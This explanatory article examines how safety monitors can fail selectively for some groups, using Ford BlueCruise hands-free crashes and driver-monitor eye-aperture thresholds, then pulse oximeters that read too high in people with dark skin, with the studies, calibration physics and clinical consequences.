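# When Safety Monitors Read Some People Worse Than Others: Evidence and Validation

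## How can a safety system fail for some of the people it watches?

A monitoring instrument is a device or piece of software that estimates a person's state. One example is a driver monitoring system, which estimates whether the driver of a car is distracted, drowsy or incapacitated, usually from a camera aimed at the face and sometimes from the steering or other signals. Such instruments matter most where a safety design relies on someone's attention or judgement. That person, the overseer, might be the driver of a car that steers itself or a reviewer who checks an AI system's actions. An instrument that engineers calibrated, trained or tested on a narrow set of people can work well on average and still fail for a particular group.

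Ford's BlueCruise, a typical design, steers the car and controls its speed on mapped motorways while the driver's hands are off the wheel, but the driver must keep watching the road. Ford counts a billion such miles in five years (Dnistran, *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*). On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph in San Antonio, Texas, and the Honda's driver died. Eight days later, another Mach-E in the same mode hit two stopped cars at 72.4 mph in Philadelphia, and both of their drivers died.

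The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, recovered data from both Fords. According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), each car's monitor classified the driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds and gave no alert in that time. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked.

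### From the driver's face to the brakes

A person's state affects the car only through a chain: body, signal, reading, threshold, response. In the Mach-E, the body is the driver's head and eyes. A camera on top of the steering column supplies the signal, a stream of images. Software turns the images into a reading of which zone the driver is looking at: windscreen, instrument cluster, central screen, side windows or footwells. Only the windscreen counts as attentive, and the threshold is five seconds of unbroken gaze anywhere else. The response starts with a visual warning, usually with a chime, then escalates to a continuous sound and an alert the driver can feel. If the driver still does not look up, the car brakes to 10 km/h or to a stop.

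In San Antonio, the camera may well have tracked the driver's eyes correctly, but Ford's threshold was too lenient. A forward glance of 0.2 seconds was enough to restart the five-second timer. During the last five seconds, the driver looked at the central screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1 and the road for 0.2. The driver looked away from the road for four of those five seconds, but the timer never came near five.

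The Philadelphia fault occurred one step earlier, in how the monitor read the driver. She was probably using a phone, which she seems to have held at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put another driver in the same position in the same model of car, the monitor consistently recorded glances at the phone as glances at the windscreen. The Philadelphia driver had also drunk alcohol, and Ford had not designed the monitor to detect impairment.

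The NTSB traced the misreadings in both crashes to Ford's design. Neither crash happened because the camera had trouble reading the driver's body, and nothing in the findings points to a gap between groups of drivers. The crashes show the harm a wrong reading can lead to, but not whether some people get more wrong readings than others. That depends on whom the engineers included when they built and tested each link.

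### Where a narrow population enters

The most obvious source of failure is calibration, in which engineers fit the rule that turns a raw signal into a reading, using data from people whose true state they know. Pulse oximeters, the fingertip clips that estimate blood oxygen from light, need such a rule, and they tend to read too high in people with dark skin.

A safety system that learns from examples may work worse for a group even when that group supplies most of the training data. In *The Dangers of Drowsiness Detection*, Grzelak and Brandao (2021) audited a detector that converts the length, size, opening speed and frequency of a person's blinks into a drowsiness score from 0 to 10. The data came from 60 people, 51 of them men. With training and test data kept apart, the detector classified 57.5% of the men's videos correctly and 70.4% of the women's. Grzelak and Brandao suspect that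 facial hair, shaded eyes and dark skin interfered with the blink measurements in many of the men. Nine women are too few to settle much, but the result is a reason not to predict where a detector will fail solely from the number of people in each group.

A less obvious source of error in the same data is the reference measurement, which testers treat as the truth. The participants filmed themselves and labelled their own state as alert, low vigilant or drowsy. Some groups may consistently underrate their sleepiness. A detector could then appear wrong about such a group when it is right, or it could learn to repeat the group's mistake and score well.

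Tests that use physical stand-ins have the same problem. A test programme built around a male crash dummy measures protection for bodies like that one. Tests of driver monitors use stand-ins too. The NTSB needed only one substitute driver to prove that the Philadelphia fault exists, because one failure is enough to prove a fault. If the monitor had worked for that driver, the result would have been very little evidence that it works for others.

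A monitor can also fail some people by using the same threshold for everyone. Eyelid aperture is the distance in millimetres between the upper and lower eyelid of an awake, attentive person. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), which sets out how Europe's new-car safety rating programme scores these systems, calls for monitors to cover apertures from 6 to 12 mm. A crude monitor might report drowsiness whenever the gap falls below 5 mm. A driver with a 12 mm aperture would have to close their eyes more than halfway to trigger it, while a driver with a 6 mm aperture could trigger it with a slight squint. Lowering the threshold to 3 mm for everyone would prevent that false alarm, but it would also let the first driver's eyes close much further before any warning came.

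### Errors that people notice and errors that they don't

The squinting driver gets a false alarm, meaning the instrument reports a problem when the person is fine. Real drivers have complained of much the same thing. In July 2022 a Chinese blogger who lost points on a driving score in an Xpeng car protested, in a translation by CnEVPost, "I really just have small eyes, not fallen asleep while driving". Yicai Global reported that Chang Yan, a car industry commentator, had also had the problem in General Motors, Voyah and Nio vehicles, and that the Voyah had blown cold air at his face in winter to keep him awake. A Xiaomi driver described in MustShareNews' *AI mistakenly flags man in China for driving while fatigued* said he got more than twenty alerts and tried widening his eyes to stop them. One owner's manual on ManualsLib lists "too small eye opening" among the conditions that may affect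 its monitor.

We can't calculate an error rate from complaints. Chang blamed algorithms based mainly on European and American bodies, and an engineer at a carmaker blamed the software's failure to recognise some facial types. Both explanations are plausible, but neither Chang nor the engineer presented a test of them.

A miss is the opposite error: the instrument detects no problem when the person is inattentive, drowsy or ill. Both Mach-E crashes involved a miss. Misses are harder to find than false alarms because a driver who looks away and hears no alert has no reason to complain to the manufacturer, and usually nobody notices the miss until something is in the road. So when one group complains a lot and another doesn't, that doesn't show that the instrument works well for the second group.

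Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the share of real problems that the instrument detects. It equals one minus the miss rate. Testers can measure it only by creating or finding real lapses and checking each against a reference measurement, which takes more work than counting warnings.

A system can also fail to read a person, which means it gets no usable signal from them, whether or not it reports the problem. Dark sunglasses, a hat or a long fringe can do this to a camera. Euro NCAP accepts a monitor that stops working in these cases, provided that the car alerts the driver within ten seconds. A driver who gets the alert can at least take the glasses off. If the software instead defaults to "attentive" when it gets no signal, the failure to read becomes a miss.

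### What an average hides

Suppose that a monitor catches 90% of lapses in four-fifths of its users and 50% in the remaining fifth, and that everybody lapses equally often. Out of 1,000 lapses:

| Users | Lapses | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths, sensitivity 90% | 800 | 720 | 80 |
| One-fifth, sensitivity 50% | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Everyone, sensitivity 82% | 1,000 | 820 | 180 |

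The monitor detects 82% of lapses on average, but it misses 50% of them in the second group, compared with 10% in the first. The second group makes up a fifth of the users and accounts for more than half of all the misses. This is selective failure, in which errors are concentrated in an identifiable group of users and hidden by a good average. Testing too few people from that group makes the average look even better. If they made up only 5% of the test participants, the same monitor would score 88%.

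A missed lapse is harmless as long as the road stays clear and the automation copes. For the system as a whole, the quantity that matters is

undetected danger = chance of a lapse × chance of a miss × chance that the automation needs help at that moment.

All three happened in San Antonio: the driver was looking mostly at a screen, the monitor missed it, and the car could not deal with what lay ahead. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control does not slow for a stationary vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford designed it this way because at long range the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and braking for a bridge endangers the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking was on but detected no hazard. Ford's effort to avoid false alarms therefore left some hazards that only an attentive driver could respond to.

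To apply the formula, suppose the automation needs help 10,000 times in each of the two groups above, and drivers are inattentive on 5% of those occasions. Each group then has 500 dangerous moments, of which the monitor misses 50 in the group it reads well and 250 in the other. The ratio is five only because the other two factors are the same for both groups. If the badly read drivers were inattentive half as often, the monitor would miss 125 of their dangerous moments, or two and a half times as many as in the well-read group. Estimating how much more risk a group bears therefore requires the other two factors as well as the gap in sensitivity.

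One also cannot simply multiply three yearly averages, because the second and third probabilities must be the ones that apply during a lapse, and the factors may rise together. For example, darkness makes it harder for emergency braking to recognise a stopped car, and many drivers are also tired when it is dark.

The formula leaves out cases where the monitor detects a lapse but its alert doesn't help. The San Antonio driver received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the impact, but the NTSB estimated that he still spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away.

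### When the automation acts on the reading

If a monitor only sounds a chime, a driver whose lapse it misses is about as safe as a driver without a monitor, though drivers who rely on the chime might be somewhat less safe. Many systems do more than sound a chime. In hands-required mode, the Mach-E tracks the driver's gaze and also checks for force on the steering wheel, but in hands-free mode it checks engagement only by gaze. If it misreads an inattentive driver as attentive in that mode, the car stays hands-free and doesn't start the braking that would otherwise follow a long lapse.

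Euro NCAP now rewards carmakers for using the reading to adjust other safety equipment. Collision warning or automatic braking must trigger at least 200 milliseconds earlier for a distracted driver than for an attentive one, because distracted drivers react more slowly. At 70 mph a car covers about six metres in that time. Lane support, which corrects a car that is drifting out of its lane, must be fully active for a distracted driver and less sensitive for an attentive one, for whom the carmaker may suppress it altogether.

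Both couplings make sense when the monitor reads the driver correctly, since an attentive driver has little use for a car that tugs at the wheel. If the monitor misses a distracted driver, the collision warning comes no earlier than it would for an attentive one, which may be no worse than in an ordinary car. But lane support can leave that driver worse off than having no monitor at all, because the car may suppress a steering correction based on the false reading. If the monitor misses distraction more often in one group, that group loses more protection.

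False alarms can do harm in the same way. Grzelak and Brandao argue that a drowsiness detector could be more dangerous than no detector for an ethnic group it reads badly. They imagine a car that restricts sudden steering or braking because it has classified an alert driver as drowsy, and another that won't start during a medical emergency. Both cars are hypothetical, but the argument applies to any car that acts on the detector's reading and doesn't let the driver override it.

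Cars increasingly rely on cameras to monitor drivers. The EU has required gaze-based distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026. Global Times' *Tesla to recall 3 million EVs in China over door-handle risk* (2026) reports that Tesla is recalling 2.74 million cars in China because their monitor gave no alert when the driver's gaze left the road during assisted driving. Tesla will fix this with a software update that improves monitoring by the cabin camera. The update should reduce missed distraction overall, but it also makes the protection depend more on how well the camera reads each driver's face.

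Much of the best evidence on selective failure comes from pulse oximeters, which measure patients, and crash dummies, which stand in for vehicle occupants. They are useful here because they have a long record and researchers have measured their failures, in the oximeter's case by comparing its readings with the oxygen in arterial blood. Neither device senses an overseer, so this evidence cannot show how often a camera misreads a driver's eyes.

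## Why do pulse oximeters read too high in people with dark skin?

Blood changes colour as it loses oxygen, and a pulse oximeter uses that change to estimate oxygen saturation. Saturation is the percentage of haemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen in the blood) that has oxygen attached. In healthy people it is usually in the high nineties. The reference measurement comes from a laboratory machine that directly analyses a sample of arterial blood.

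Many oximeters read higher in people with dark skin than in people with light skin who have the same true saturation. The average difference is often about one percentage point, and some models show none. But even a small overestimate can make a patient's saturation look safe when they need oxygen, which can delay treatment.

### From light to a percentage

An oximeter shines red light (wavelength about 660 nanometres) and infrared light (about 900 nanometres) through the fingertip, and a sensor measures how much of each gets through. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs far more red light than haemoglobin with oxygen, but the difference is much smaller for infrared light.

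Skin, bone and veins absorb most of the light, but they absorb about the same amount from moment to moment. Arteries swell with each heartbeat, and the extra blood makes the light at the sensor dip slightly. Engineers call the size of the dip AC and the steady level DC, by analogy with alternating and direct current. The oximeter divides AC by DC for each light and then compares the two:

R = (AC red / DC red) / (AC infrared / DC infrared)

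Blood that is short of oxygen absorbs more red light, which deepens the red dip and raises R.

Light scatters through a finger in complicated ways, so saturation can't be calculated accurately from R using physics alone. Manufacturers have to calibrate the device on volunteers whose oxygen they lower in a laboratory. Leeb, Auchus and colleagues (2024), in *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia*, used the same kind of procedure to test finished oximeters. Over about 20 minutes, healthy adults breathed gas with less and less oxygen, which lowered their saturation to a series of levels between 100% and 70%. Once the saturation was steady at each level, the researchers drew arterial blood and recorded the oximeter's reading.

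For calibration, engineers record R at each level and fit a curve through the points. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, give a simple form of it:

SpO2 = C1 − C2 × R

SpO2 is the oximeter's estimate of saturation, and C1 and C2 are constants chosen to fit the line to the volunteers' data. With C1 at 110 and C2 at 25, a common textbook approximation, an R of 0.5 gives 97.5% and an R of 1 gives 85%. The constants depend on who volunteered, and Benner and colleagues estimate that about 85% of a typical US calibration group is light-skinned.

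### Why melanin should cancel out, and why it may not

Melanin, the pigment that makes skin dark, absorbs a lot of red light. But it sits in the outer skin and doesn't pulse, so in principle it should not affect R. Suppose the steady red signal is 100 units and each heartbeat lowers it by 2. Darker skin that blocks 60% of the red light would cut the steady signal to 40 and the dip to 0.8. The dip is 2% of the steady signal in both cases.

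This argument works only if each light has a single wavelength. Oximeters use light-emitting diodes (LEDs), whose light covers a band tens of nanometres wide. Melanin blocks the shorter wavelengths in the band more than the longer ones, so the red light that reaches the blood has a slightly longer average wavelength. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs less at longer red wavelengths, so the red dip shrinks, R falls and the reading goes up.

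In an example with invented numbers, an LED emits equal amounts of light at just two red wavelengths. In a patient who is short of oxygen, each heartbeat dims the shorter wavelength by 3% and the longer one by 2%, so the total dims by 2.5%. If the patient's skin lets through 20% of the shorter wavelength and 30% of the longer, the longer wavelength makes up 60% of the remaining light, and the total dims by only 2.4%. If the infrared light dims by 2.5% in both cases, R falls from 1 to 0.96, and the textbook line gives 86% instead of 85%.

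The error should grow as oxygen falls, because the absorption of haemoglobin without oxygen changes steeply with wavelength in the red band. Absorption changes little with wavelength in the infrared, so a similar shift there causes less error.

In *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* (2025), Pologe, You and colleagues tested this explanation with a nail polish that, like melanin, blocks shorter red wavelengths more than longer ones. A coat of polish shifted the central wavelength of a red LED's light by about 7 nanometres. They pumped human blood through artificial fingers and put either a clear or a polish-coated glass slide in the light's path. The polish made an ordinary oximeter read too high at low saturations. A prototype that used lasers, whose red light spans less than one nanometre of wavelength, read the same with either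 slide.

They then lowered the oxygen of nine volunteers with light skin and nine with dark skin. These were the average errors, in percentage points:

| Device | Light skin | Dark skin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masimo Rad-97 (LED) | +2.27 | +3.07 | 0.80 |
| Medtronic PM1000N (LED) | +1.03 | +3.25 | 2.22 |
| Laser prototypes | −0.01 | +0.26 | 0.27 |

The results match the theory, but 18 people is a small sample, and four of the five authors worked for the company that owns the prototype. Blaney and Fantini (2026), in *Broad-linewidth sources result in a skin-tone bias in noninvasive optical measurement*, reached a similar conclusion by simulation. In their model, the calibration curve depended on melanin when the LEDs had a bandwidth of 50 nanometres, but not with ideal lasers. The simulated error shrank as the bandwidth narrowed. Real oximeter LEDs have bandwidths of roughly 20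 to 50 nanometres.

It is still unclear how much of the gap the LEDs explain. *Monte Carlo simulation of the effect of melanin concentration on light–tissue interactions* (Al-Halawani, Qassem and Kyriacou, 2024) had already produced different calibration curves for different skin tones without including the LEDs' spread of wavelengths. Blaney and Fantini suggest that this may have come from modelling choices, such as letting all the blood in the skin pulse, including blood in the veins, but they also think both effects may be real and add up. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* (Putcha and colleagues, 2025) found that, in live pigs, red light responded less to changes in oxygen when it passed through pigmented skin. This is good evidence that pigment can cause the error in living tissue, but we would expect the same result under either explanation.

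*Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) explains that less red light reaches the sensor through dark skin, which makes the readings more scattered. This noise is a separate problem from readings that are too high, because scatter alone doesn't necessarily raise the average. Lasers wouldn't necessarily fix the noise, since melanin dims their light too.

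If the optics cause the gap, calibration determines which patients get the inaccurate readings. Benner and colleagues point out that if engineers fitted the calibration curve mostly on people with dark skin, oximeters would read too low in people with light skin and give them more false alarms. Using a more mixed group of volunteers would redistribute the errors without removing them.

### The first comparisons

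Doctors have had evidence of the problem for more than thirty years. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* describes a 1990 study in which Amal Jubran and Martin Tobin compared oximeter readings with arterial blood measurements in 54 intensive care patients, 29 Black and 25 White, whose skin they judged by eye. Errors of more than four points were more common in the Black patients (27%) than in the White patients (11%).

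Philip Bickler and colleagues (2005) tested three oximeters on 11 people with dark skin and 10 with light skin in a laboratory, where they could control the volunteers' oxygen. When true saturation was between 60% and 70%, the oximeters read 3.6 points too high on average in the dark-skinned group and 0.4 in the light-skinned group. The gap narrowed at higher saturations. In a follow-up study at the same laboratory, John Feiner and colleagues (2007) compared clip-on and adhesive sensors on 36 volunteers of varied skin tone. They again found larger errors in dark skin at low saturation, and the size of the error also depended on the make of oximeter and the type of sensor.

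A patient with an oxygen saturation of 65% is in an emergency, and a reading of 69% still makes that obvious. So these experiments did not show how often the error would mislead anyone on an ordinary ward.

### Hidden low oxygen

Hidden low oxygen, or occult hypoxaemia, occurs when the oximeter gives an acceptable reading but an arterial blood sample shows low saturation. Michael Sjoding and colleagues measured how common it was in a letter published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in December 2020. They paired oximeter readings with arterial samples in two sets of hospital records from patients receiving extra oxygen. One set, according to Physician's Weekly (2021), covered 1,333 White and 276 Black patients at the University of Michigan. The other covered 7,342 White and 1,050 Black patients at several hospitals.

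The researchers counted how often arterial saturation was below 88% when the oximeter read 92% to 96%. At Michigan, this was the case for 12% of such readings from Black patients and 4% of those from White patients, according to a summary of the letter by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020). At the other hospitals, the figures were 17% and 6%.

Benner and colleagues show how a threefold difference can arise even when the average error is only about one point. They used a meta-analysis by Parr and colleagues (2024), *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, which found that oximeters read an average of 1.16 points too high for Black patients and 0.44 for White patients, with standard deviations of 4.48 and 3.80. A patient with a reading of 94% has a true saturation below 88% only if the reading is more than six points too high. If errors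 follow a bell curve, this happens to about 14% of Black patients with that reading and 7% of White patients.

In this calculation, the scatter of the errors matters as much as their average. If the Black patients had the White patients' average error but kept their own scatter, the 14% would fall only to about 11%. Subtracting a fixed amount from every dark-skinned patient's reading would therefore remove only about half of the gap.

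The hospital figures can also mislead because they are percentages of reassuring readings, so they depend on how many patients in each group actually had low oxygen. Suppose an oximeter misses 20% of low-oxygen cases in every group and never gives a false alarm. If 100 out of 1,000 patients in one group have low oxygen, 20 of the 920 reassuring readings are wrong, or 2.2%. If 200 out of 1,000 have it in another group, 40 of 840 are wrong, or 4.8%. The second rate is more than twice the first, although the oximeter works equally well for both groups.

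The time between the blood sample and the oximeter reading is another source of error. In hospital records the sample may come several minutes before or after the reading, and staff often take it because the patient seems to be getting worse. For the 1,061 children in *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* (2022), the median gap was four minutes. This delay probably made the oximeters look less accurate than they were. But the median was the same for Black and White children, and hidden low oxygen still occurred in 9.6% of the Black children's measurements and 5.8% of the White children's. The delay could explain that difference only if the Black children's oxygen was changing faster.

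Bickler and Tremper (2022), in an editorial about a similar study by Burnett and colleagues, also noted that shivering, a misplaced probe or weak blood flow can all cause errors, and that the study had controlled for none of them. Its Black patients were also older on average, at 62 versus 52. Researchers can use records like these to establish that hidden low oxygen is more common in Black patients, but not to determine how much of the difference comes from skin.

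### What counts as dark skin?

Most hospital studies use the race in the patient's record because it is already there, but it is a poor guide to pigment. Leeb and colleagues cite data from many countries showing that skin colour varies as widely within racial and ethnic groups as between them. Recorded race may also be linked to age, illness and which hospital a patient goes to, so a difference in oximeter accuracy between racial groups may not be due to skin colour.

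The Fitzpatrick scale has six types and is meant to describe how easily skin burns and tans. Oximeter researchers often skip the questions about sunburn and match a face to a printed chart instead, and the charts' colours vary. The Monk scale avoids that variation because its ten tones have standard colours, but someone still has to judge the match.

A spectrophotometer avoids the judgement by measuring the light that skin reflects. Two of its numbers are L*, which runs from dark to light, and b*, which rises as the colour gets yellower. Together they give the individual typology angle, or ITA, in degrees:

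ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180 / π

Skin with an L* of 65 and a b* of 15 has an ITA of 45°, and skin with an L* of 35 and the same b* has an ITA of −45°. Skin above 41° is usually classed as light or very light, skin below −30° as dark, and skin in between as intermediate, tan or brown.

The choice of scale can change who counts as dark-skinned. Leeb and colleagues tested 11 oximeters on groups drawn from 34 volunteers, and US guidance required at least 15% of each group to be "darkly pigmented" without defining the term. All 11 groups met the requirement when judged by the Fitzpatrick chart, but nine failed when dark skin was defined as an individual typology angle (ITA) below −30°. The foreheads of people the researchers had classified as Fitzpatrick type III ranged from light to brown. A study that counts medium skin as dark will probably underestimate the effect of dark skin.

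Even ITA depends on where it is measured. It ranged from −66° to 45° on the volunteers' foreheads but only from −3° to 41° on their finger pads, so none of the finger pads counted as dark under the −30° rule. The light passes through the pad, but it also scatters through the rest of the finger, and researchers haven't settled which site matters most.

### Studies that measured skin colour

Leeb and colleagues sorted volunteers by the ITA of the finger's upper side and found that ten of the 11 oximeters had a larger overall error in the darkest third than in the lightest, and seven read higher in the darkest third. Their laboratory, at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), runs the Open Oximetry Project, which tests oximeters independently of the manufacturers. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025), a later comparison of 34 models, weakened the general claim that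 oximeters read higher in dark skin than in light skin, because only 11 of the models did so across the range from 70% to 100%. Eighteen models could pass or fail a test depending on which volunteers the researchers included. Some differences between models may therefore be due to chance, since one or two unusual people can change the result for a small group.

The British study of home oximeters is much larger. During the pandemic, England's National Health Service (NHS) supplied fingertip oximeters to covid patients at home. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five of these models on 903 patients in 24 intensive care units. The study had 11,018 pairs of measurements. Staff took each arterial sample immediately after the oximeter reading, which removes most of the timing problem. The researchers deliberately recruited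 many people with darker skin and measured ITA on the back of the hand.

At the same true saturation, all five models read higher for a patient with dark skin (ITA −44°) than for one with light skin (ITA 46°), by an average of 0.6 to 1.5 points depending on the model. All five also read too low at high saturations and too high at low ones. Dark skin could therefore make readings more accurate at high saturations, because it offset some of the under-reading. Below a certain saturation, which varied by model, it made the error worse.

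NHS guidance told patients at home to seek medical help if the reading was 94% or lower. The researchers therefore counted a miss when the oximeter showed more than 94% but true saturation was 92% or less. Across the models, the miss rate ranged from 1.2% to 26.9% for light skin and from 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin. Depending on the model, the rate for dark skin was 2.3 to 7.1 times the rate for light skin. False alarms were more common for light skin.

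A shift of a point or so can do this because many readings lie close to the threshold. Suppose patients have a true saturation of 91%, and one oximeter model shows an average of 93% for those with light skin, with a standard deviation of 2 points. About 31% of their readings will be above 94%. If dark skin adds 1.5 points, that share rises to about 60%. With a second model that averages 90% for light skin, the same 1.5 points would raise the share from 2% to 11%. A patient with dark skin would be far safer with the second model, even though skin colour shifts both models' readings equally.

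The standard measure of an oximeter's accuracy hardly changes in such a case. It is called the root mean square error, and it combines the average error with the scatter:

A_RMS = √(average error² + standard deviation²)

With a standard deviation of 3 points, raising the average error from zero to one point increases A_RMS only from 3 to 3.16. Martin and colleagues found no consistent pattern in A_RMS across skin tones, even though the miss rates differed so much. A separate alarm threshold for people with dark skin would not fully solve the problem, because the oximeters tended to be worse at telling low oxygen from adequate oxygen in darker skin whatever the threshold. This fits the extra scatter in Benner and colleagues' figures.

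The gap was smaller in EquiOx, a study at a San Francisco hospital. Researchers compared oximeter readings with blood samples taken at the same time from 631 intensive care patients, and measured skin tone with the Monk scale and a spectrophotometer. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025), the oximeters read too low in every skin group, by a median of 1.7 points overall. After adjustment, readings were 0.5 points higher in patients with dark skin than in those with light skin, and so were slightly closer, on average, to the blood measurements.

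This contradicts the British study less than it seems to, since that study's oximeters also read too low at high saturations. An average over all patients is a poor measure of accuracy in the few with low oxygen, whom the oximeter is supposed to find. In EquiOx, 20% of readings were too high. These were more likely in patients who had dark skin or were Black, and in those with low oxygen, weak blood flow, diabetes or a low body temperature.

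*Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures* (2026) reports how many observations in OpenOximetry data had an oximeter reading of 90% or more but an arterial saturation below 90%. These made up 6.6% of observations in people with light skin, 6.2% in people with medium skin and 18.9% in people with dark skin. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a study that groups medium and dark skin together could miss most of the problem.

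### Why some studies find no gap

The systematic review *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation* (2024) covers 18 studies that followed patients prospectively and used arterial blood as the reference, and nine of them reported no inaccuracy related to skin tone. The largest of the nine had 400 patients, but only one had dark skin, so it could compare only light skin with medium. Another, with 295 patients in an emergency department, found no difference in average error or scatter, but the oximeter more often gave an unstable signal in people with darker skin. A comparison of completed readings can easily leave out such failures to read.

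*The accuracy of pulse oximetry in measuring oxygen saturation* (2022) pooled eight studies and found that oximeters read an average of 1.11 points too high in people with dark skin (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 1.93). The studies contained 24 separate evaluations, and those within the same study differed far more than chance would explain, so the average may poorly predict the error of any one oximeter model.

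Some manufacturers report very small gaps. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* (Barker and Wilson, 2023) found average errors near zero in both Black and White volunteers. Both authors held positions at Masimo, which makes the oximeters. *Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults* (Khanna, Beard and colleagues, 2023) used more than 10,000 readings and found a gap of only 0.28 points at low saturation. Several of its authors worked for GE HealthCare. These results deserve some weight, since UCSF's independent tests also found many models without a gap. But Masimo's volunteers were healthy people tested in a laboratory, without the poor circulation common in intensive care.

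Weak blood flow shrinks the pulsing part of the signal, and melanin weakens it further. JournalFeed's *Pulse Oximetry’s Color Bias* summarises a laboratory study of 146 healthy volunteers. When volunteers had dark skin and weak blood flow in the finger, a Masimo oximeter missed low oxygen in 30.2% of cases and a Nellcor oximeter in 7.9%. With stronger blood flow, both devices had similar miss rates in dark, medium and light skin. Poor circulation may therefore have made the gap in the British intensive care patients larger than it would be for people using the same oximeters at home.

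Weak blood flow may also change which oximeter is best. Pologe and colleagues excluded readings with weak blood flow and found a smaller skin-colour gap in Masimo's device than in the one from Medtronic, which owns the Nellcor brand. The two studies may have tested different models, so blood flow may not be the only reason their rankings differ. Still, a hospital that relies on tests of healthy volunteers with warm hands could choose the worse oximeter for its sickest dark-skinned patients.

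## What harm has oximeter error done, and what tests do regulators now ask for?

Suppose a hospital gives patients extra oxygen when an oximeter reads below 92%. One patient's true saturation is 87%, but the oximeter shows 93%. The patient gets no extra oxygen until someone takes a blood sample, the reading falls below 92%, or the patient looks worse.

Researchers have good evidence that oximeters miss low oxygen more often in Black patients than in White patients, and that patients whose low oxygen is missed tend to get treatment later. It is much less clear how many of these patients suffer lasting harm because of the delay.

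### Later treatment

Treatment delays were easier to measure during the covid pandemic because hospitals tied treatment to an oxygen saturation threshold. At HCA Healthcare, a US hospital chain, covid patients qualified for the antiviral remdesivir and the steroid dexamethasone once their saturation fell below 94%.

Ashraf Fawzy and colleagues published an early study of such delays in 2022. They compared oximeter readings with arterial samples in 1,216 covid patients. The oximeters read about 1.2 percentage points of saturation higher for Black patients and 1.1 points higher for Hispanic patients than for White ones. (The commentary *Undiagnosed and Undertreated* mistakenly quotes these figures as percentages of patients.) The researchers then used a statistical model to predict patients' true saturation and estimate when they had qualified for treatment. Among patients whose eligibility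 staff eventually recognised, the delay was a median of one hour longer for Black patients than for White patients, according to *Race, oxygen exposure, and retinopathy of prematurity*. Since the model already included the average gap between the groups, it was likely to produce some delay.

Fawzy, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry*, used real measurements instead of predictions, from the records of 24,504 covid patients in HCA hospitals who had an oximeter reading within ten minutes of an arterial sample. At least once during their stay, 18.3% of Black patients, 20.9% of Hispanic patients and 13.0% of White patients had hidden low oxygen. The rates per measurement were much lower, at 4.9%, 5.1% and 3.5%, because most patients had several measurements, any of which could be wrong.

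The researchers then studied 8,635 patients who arrived with oximeter readings of at least 94% without extra oxygen. They counted a patient's need for treatment as hidden if the first arterial sample was below 94% while the oximeter still showed 94% or more. The odds of a hidden need were 46% higher for Black patients than for White patients (95% confidence interval 23% to 72%) and 18% higher for Hispanic patients (1% to 39%).

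Patients with a hidden need got their first dose after a median of 7.3 hours, compared with 6.5 hours for patients whose oximeter also showed low oxygen. This 48-minute difference may not be entirely due to the oximeter. An oximeter is more likely to show 94% when true saturation is 93% than when it is 85%, so patients with a hidden need were probably less ill, and doctors may have treated them less urgently for that reason. The main analysis adjusted for age, weight and existing illnesses, but not for how severe the covid was. Also adjusting for blood pressure and temperature barely changed the result.

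However, the study could include only patients who had an arterial sample. If staff didn't take a sample because a high oximeter reading reassured them, that patient isn't in the data, so some of the longest delays may be missing.

Fawzy and colleagues also found that patients with a hidden need had 2.4 times the odds of returning to hospital within 30 days (1.39 to 4.18). The interval is wide because the reported percentages imply only about 75 readmissions among roughly 3,500 patients. A typical delay of 48 minutes also seems unlikely to more than double readmissions. Falsely high readings might have led staff to send some patients home too early, but the study did not test this. Among patients whose need was hidden, neither the treatment delay nor the readmission result differed significantly by race. In this study, a wrong reading seemed to do similar harm regardless of race, but Black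 patients had more wrong readings.

Oximeter error may also have delayed transfers to intensive care. If doctors transfer everyone at the same oximeter reading, patients whose oximeters read high will be sicker by the time they move. *Differential pulse oximetry readings between ethnic groups and delayed transfer* covers 748 adults with covid at a large teaching hospital. Their oximeter readings at transfer were similar across ethnic groups, but median arterial saturation was 94.4% in White patients, 93.0% in Black and mixed-ethnicity patients and 91.6% in Indian and Pakistani patients. White patients were taking 26 breaths a minute on average, and the other two groups 30 or 31. Some patients may have been breathing faster because they came to hospital later in their illness, but that wouldn't explain why patients with similar oximeter readings had different arterial saturations.

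*A requirement for the use of supplementary oxygen*, a letter about covid deaths in England and Wales, notes that guidelines recommended steroids for patients who were already receiving oxygen. A falsely high oximeter reading could therefore delay both oxygen and a drug that reduces deaths by 18%. The letter suggests that this may have contributed to the higher death rate among people with ancestry outside the UK.

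Some diagnoses depend on how far oxygen falls. In sleep apnoea, breathing repeatedly weakens or stops during sleep, and clinics often use an oximeter to judge its severity. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study by Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, that compared oximeter-based scoring with measurements of airflow. Oximeter-based scoring detected roughly 20% fewer of the breathing events in Black participants than in White participants.

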